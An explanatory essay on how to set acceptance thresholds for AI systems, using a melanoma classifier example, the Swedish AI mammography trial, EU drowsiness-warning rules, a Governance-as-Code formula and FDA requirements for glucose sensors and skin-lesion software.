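An acceptance threshold is the score, fixed before testing, that a particular system must reach. General laws and standards don't set this number because tasks differ too much. Even if the makers of the lesion classifier knew exactly how many melanomas it would catch in use, they would still have to decide whether that was enough. They can base the threshold on how well doctors do now, how much harm people will tolerate, what comparable systems achieve, or what they have promised their customers.

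### No worse than current practice

A system that replaces an existing method can reasonably be expected to perform no worse. No test can show that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers choose the largest loss in performance they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The new method passes if the confidence interval for the difference in performance excludes a loss that large.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of this type. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening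 misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Under the protocol's 20% margin, the rate with AI had to be less than 1.2 times the rate without it.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 15%. The trial also didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. There was clearer evidence of a benefit in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity of 98.5%.

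Choosing the 20% margin required a judgment that data alone could not settle. At the control group's rate, the margin amounts to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and people can disagree about whether a lighter workload for radiologists would justify that risk. But because the margin was in the protocol, the researchers couldn't adjust it to fit the result.

This approach is weak if current practice is poor, as it may be. Standard reading missed about a quarter of the cancers in the control group, and a system that was no worse could miss as many. Small losses can also add up. If a hospital replaced its method four times, and each new method had almost 20% more interval cancers than the last, the rate would roughly double even though every replacement had passed. Comparing each new method with the original would prevent this.

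The makers must also choose whom to compare the system with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether it should match the average person or the best one, and whether it must do so on every metric. They suggest that a triage system could perform worse than the existing procedure and still be acceptable if it directs scarce appointments to the patients most likely to need them. They also note an argument for holding AI to a higher standard than people, because its decisions may be biased or hard to contest.

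Suppose doctors who examine patients' photographs catch 90% of melanomas, and a clinic would accept a classifier whose sensitivity is five percentage points lower. The threshold for the classifier's sensitivity is then 85%. This treats the doctors' 90% as exact, although it is also an estimate. A better test would give the doctors and the classifier the same photographs and calculate a paired confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity.

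### Working back from tolerable harm

When there is no existing method to compare with, the makers can start from the harm that people would accept. For missed melanomas,

minimum sensitivity = 1 − tolerable harm / (prevalence × chance that a miss causes serious harm)

where tolerable harm is the number of seriously harmed patients per patient examined. Suppose 5% of lesions are melanomas, one miss in five causes serious harm because the other patients return in time, and the clinic would tolerate 15 serious harms per 10,000 patients. The minimum sensitivity is 1 − 0.0015 / (0.05 × 0.2), or 85%. The same reasoning applies to wrongful decisions. For a system that detects benefit fraud, the calculation would start from the number of honest claimants who could acceptably lose their payments, and would give a minimum specificity.

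The minimum sensitivity depends partly on the chance that a miss causes serious harm, which is hard to estimate. If that chance were 10% instead of 20%, the minimum would be 70%, and if it were 40%, the minimum would be 92.5%.

A limit per patient examined also fails when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 0.5%, missing every melanoma would seriously harm only 10 patients in 10,000, so the program that calls every lesion benign would pass. The makers can avoid this by setting the limit per patient with melanoma. Somebody must still decide what that limit should be, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think this takes the most value judgement for new procedures, which have nothing to be compared against.

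### The state of the art and the provider's own promises

The AI Act ties its requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a provider can look at what good systems of the same type achieve. If comparable lesion classifiers caught 97% of melanomas on similar photographs, a threshold of 85% would be hard to defend even if it met the clinic's limit on harm. But published scores may come from easier test sets or from test data that leaked into training, and the best available system may still be inadequate.

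The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets a low acceptance threshold for systems that infer from a car's movements that the driver is drowsy. In a simulator test with at least ten people, either the system's average sensitivity must be above 40% or the lower limit of a 90% interval must be above 20%. The Commission wanted a "realistic and attainable" level, given how much drowsiness varies between people and how immature the technology was. In March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN forum adopted a vehicle regulation based on the EU one.

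So a warning system can miss more than half of drowsy episodes and still be approved. This is defensible mainly because a car without the system would give no warning. The same miss rate would be indefensible for an app that told people they needn't see a doctor. If the best systems fall short of the limit on harm, the makers should keep the limit and narrow the intended purpose, for example to giving dermatologists a second opinion. The drowsiness criteria also set no numerical limit on false alarms, only a general duty to minimise errors, so a system that warned constantly could score well.

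The provider's declared performance is the easiest threshold to obtain. If a provider has told hospitals that its classifier catches 90% of melanomas, it can require each new version to come within a few percentage points of that figure. This protects customers from a product that performs worse than described, but not from one whose declared performance is low.

### Passing on the score or on its lower bound

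Suppose the makers require a sensitivity of at least 85%. The classifier caught 90 of the 100 test melanomas, so it passes if they compare the point estimate, 90%, with the threshold. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%, so the classifier fails if the lower limit has to reach 85%.

The choice between these rules determines who bears more of the risk of a misleading test. A classifier with a true sensitivity of only 80% has about a one in eight chance of catching at least 85 of 100 test melanomas, which is enough to pass on the point estimate. To pass on the lower bound, it would have to catch at least 92, which would happen about once in a thousand tests. The lower bound therefore protects patients better, but providers may see a good system fail because the test was too small.

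At the same measured rate, the makers would need to test the classifier on about 200 melanomas for it to pass. If it caught 180 of 200, the lower limit would be 85.1%. At the clinic's prevalence, collecting that many melanomas means testing 4,000 lesions instead of 2,000. Even then, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% would have only slightly better than an even chance of passing, because it would often catch slightly fewer than 180. For a 90% chance, the makers would need about 470 melanomas.

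They must also set the confidence level in advance. Some rules use a one-sided 95% bound, which allows a 5% chance of error at the lower end, compared with 2.5% for the usual two-sided interval. The classifier's one-sided bound is 84.0%, so it would still fail, but it would need only about 140 melanomas at the same detection rate to pass.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should have to pass for every relevant group. With ten melanomas on dark skin, the classifier couldn't pass on the lower bound even if it caught all of them, because that bound would be 72%. Even with no misses, it would need at least 22 melanomas to pass. A provider without enough cases can collect more, or can exclude dark skin from the intended purpose, which avoids an unsupported claim but leaves those patients without the tool.

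### A floor for blurred photographs

The threshold of 85% applies to sharp photographs, so the makers need another for blurred ones. They could cap the gap, as the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 does when it compares the drop in performance with a tolerance. Or they could set a floor, such as a sensitivity of at least 80% under a blur of 0.3 mm. The table compares a cap of five points with floors of 85% for sharp and 80% for blurred photographs, using point estimates for simplicity:

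| Classifier | Sharp | Blurred | Gap | Cap on the gap | Two floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 20 points | Fails | Fails |
| A more accurate one | 96% | 88% | 8 points | Fails | Passes |
| A less accurate one | 84% | 80% | 4 points | Passes | Fails |
| One that flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points | Passes | Fails |

The cap rejects the best classifier and accepts a useless one. Adding the floor for sharp photographs would exclude the useless one, but the best would still fail. Together, the cap and that floor guarantee a sensitivity of at least 80% on blurred photographs (85% minus five points), but the second floor guarantees this directly. The only other effect of the cap is to reject classifiers that do well enough on blurred photographs but much better on sharp ones. It also gives developers an incentive to make the system worse on sharp photographs, because that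 shrinks the gap.

A large gap is still worth investigating, because a classifier that loses eight points at 0.3 mm may lose far more at 0.4 mm. A separate floor at each severity that matters guards against this. A single floor for the average over all photographs would be too weak. If a fifth of the photographs were blurred, the original classifier would pass with an average of 86%, even though it would miss three in ten melanomas in the blurred ones.

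The floor for blurred photographs can be lower than for sharp ones if people accept some loss in poor conditions, but the makers have to justify the difference. Tamponi and colleagues say the tolerated deviation should be smaller where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions. Both sharp and blurred photographs also need a floor for specificity.

### A formula for the threshold

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula that combines the state of the art with the provider's own claims. They designed it for the robustness of generative AI systems, where the score is the share of adversarial tests that a system withstands:

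deployment threshold = max(domain floor, declared baseline − tolerated loss)

The domain floor comes from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the provider also declares the largest loss it will tolerate. Before each release, software checks that the measured score reaches the threshold and records the three inputs and their sources so that an assessor can challenge them.

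For sensitivity, a floor of 80%, a baseline of 90% and a tolerated loss of five points give a threshold of 85%. If the provider declared a baseline of only 82%, the threshold would fall to the floor of 80%. If it declared 96%, the threshold would be 91%, and a classifier that scored 90% would fail. A provider can therefore get a lower threshold by declaring a lower baseline, and only the floor protects the public from a provider that declares too low a baseline. The proposal's second check, that the threshold is at least as high as the floor, adds no protection because the formula already ensures it.

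The baseline is more useful for detecting decline after release. One chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied, which was built for regulated advice, drew on a collection of documents that its operators rebuilt weekly without reassessing the system. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of hallucinations (invented statements) rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The model hadn't changed, so testing only after retraining would have missed the problem.

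The formula doesn't account for sampling error. The chatbot withstood 92% of 200 attacks and gave prohibited advice in response to the other 8%. That score would clear a 90% threshold, but the lower limit of its 95% interval is about 87%. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the inputs rest on expert judgement for now and that they tested the approach on only two systems. Setting the threshold still involves a value judgement, but the formula helps an assessor locate it.

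### Numbers that regulators have set

For some narrow tasks, regulators do set numbers. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022) covers sensors that measure a patient's glucose continuously and can send the readings to an automatic insulin pump. Manufacturers must compare the readings with laboratory blood tests. For adults, the lower one-sided 95% bound for the share of close readings must exceed these floors:

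| Sensor reading | Within 15 mg/dL or 15% | Within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% | 99% |

The FDA sets the tolerance for a glucose sensor's error in mg/dL for the lowest readings and in per cent for the others. Small errors may be fairly common, but large ones must be rare. Some errors are banned entirely. For example, the sensor may never read above 180 mg/dL when the blood value is below 70 mg/dL, because this could lead a pump to give insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low. The FDA sets no numerical threshold for robustness to interfering substances such as medicines, and requires only that performance be "clinically acceptable".

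A second example, close to the lesion classifier, is software that helps doctors trained in skin cancer to assess suspicious lesions. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), an FDA order, requires a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions with high metastatic potential, such as melanoma, unless the manufacturer gives a clinical justification for less. It sets no minimum specificity, but the manufacturer must justify the software's specificity. Doctors must also be more accurate with the software than without it.

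One commenter had recommended that the lower confidence bound exceed 90%. In its reply, the FDA referred to "at least 90 percent" and did not mention a bound. If the lesion classifier caught 90 of 100 melanomas, its point estimate would be 90%, but it would have to catch 96 for the lower bound to exceed 90%. This stricter test is demanding, but some devices can meet it. DermaSensor, which makes a skin-lesion device for doctors who aren't dermatologists, reports a sensitivity of 95.5% with a lower bound of 91.7%.

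The order doesn't cover phone apps for the public. The FDA's advisory panel thought thresholds should be higher for devices that work alone than for those that assist a doctor, so the app's makers could not simply adopt the 90% threshold.

### Who should decide

Where no regulator has set a threshold, the provider can choose one, run the test and declare that the system passed, so critics can fairly object that providers are assessing their own systems. Several safeguards help, but each is incomplete.

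The AI Act requires providers to fix the threshold in advance, but they can still choose a low one. Outsiders also need proof of when the threshold was set. The Swedish researchers registered their trial publicly, whereas an AI provider may record its threshold only in its own files. Depositing the test plan with an outside body would be an inexpensive way to prove the date.

Outside testing works best if the tester controls the cases. For drowsiness warnings, the manufacturer runs the main test, and a technical service, the body that checks vehicles for approval, reviews the report and may inspect the raw data. The service also runs its own test, but the manufacturer proposes the protocol, and the service may repeat a failed run up to twice. A system with a 40% chance of giving a warning in each run would therefore pass 78% of the time. A tester with its own unseen photographs of melanomas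 and a fixed number of attempts would provide much stronger evidence.

Publishing the results and the reasons for the threshold lets customers apply their own thresholds. The FDA's order on skin-lesion software requires labels to give sensitivity, specificity, confidence intervals and results for relevant subgroups. A hospital that wanted a lower bound of 85% could see that the lesion classifier falls short, whatever threshold its makers had chosen. Someone who downloads an app to check a mole is much less likely to read the figures this way.

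Monitoring after release can reveal that a threshold was too low or that the test was misleading. The FDA requires this monitoring for skin-lesion software unless the pre-release evidence is sufficient, partly to learn about groups with few cases. But monitoring is slow. Manufacturers generally have up to 36 months after approval of the study plan to enrol all the patients. Missed cancers also take time to appear, because patients whom the software clears may not have a biopsy. The Swedish trial counted interval cancers for up to two years after screening. A provider should therefore decide before release what result would make it withdraw the system.

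These safeguards make it harder to cheat, but they don't settle how much harm is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call thresholds the most evidently "techno-normative" part of an evaluation, meaning that a technical choice contains a value judgement. That judgement also depends on the earlier choices of metric, weighting and test data, so nobody can assess a threshold of 85% without knowing what is being measured and on whom. At a sensitivity of 85%, the lesion classifier, whose specificity is 90%, is better than referring everyone only if a missed melanoma is no worse than 114 needless referrals. A provider can calculate that figure, but it has no special authority to decide that patients should accept it, and it profits from a lenient threshold.

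For narrow tasks such as detecting melanoma, a public authority is better placed to set a minimum, with room for justified exceptions. Before the FDA set the 90% threshold, it consulted an expert panel and received comments from more than 50 people and organisations. Most of the panel thought there was too little information to set such requirements. The FDA set them but had to publish its reasons. For tasks without a public minimum, the provider should at least agree the threshold before the test with people who would be affected by the system's errors, such as patients and their doctors, and record any objections for the authority that inspects the file.
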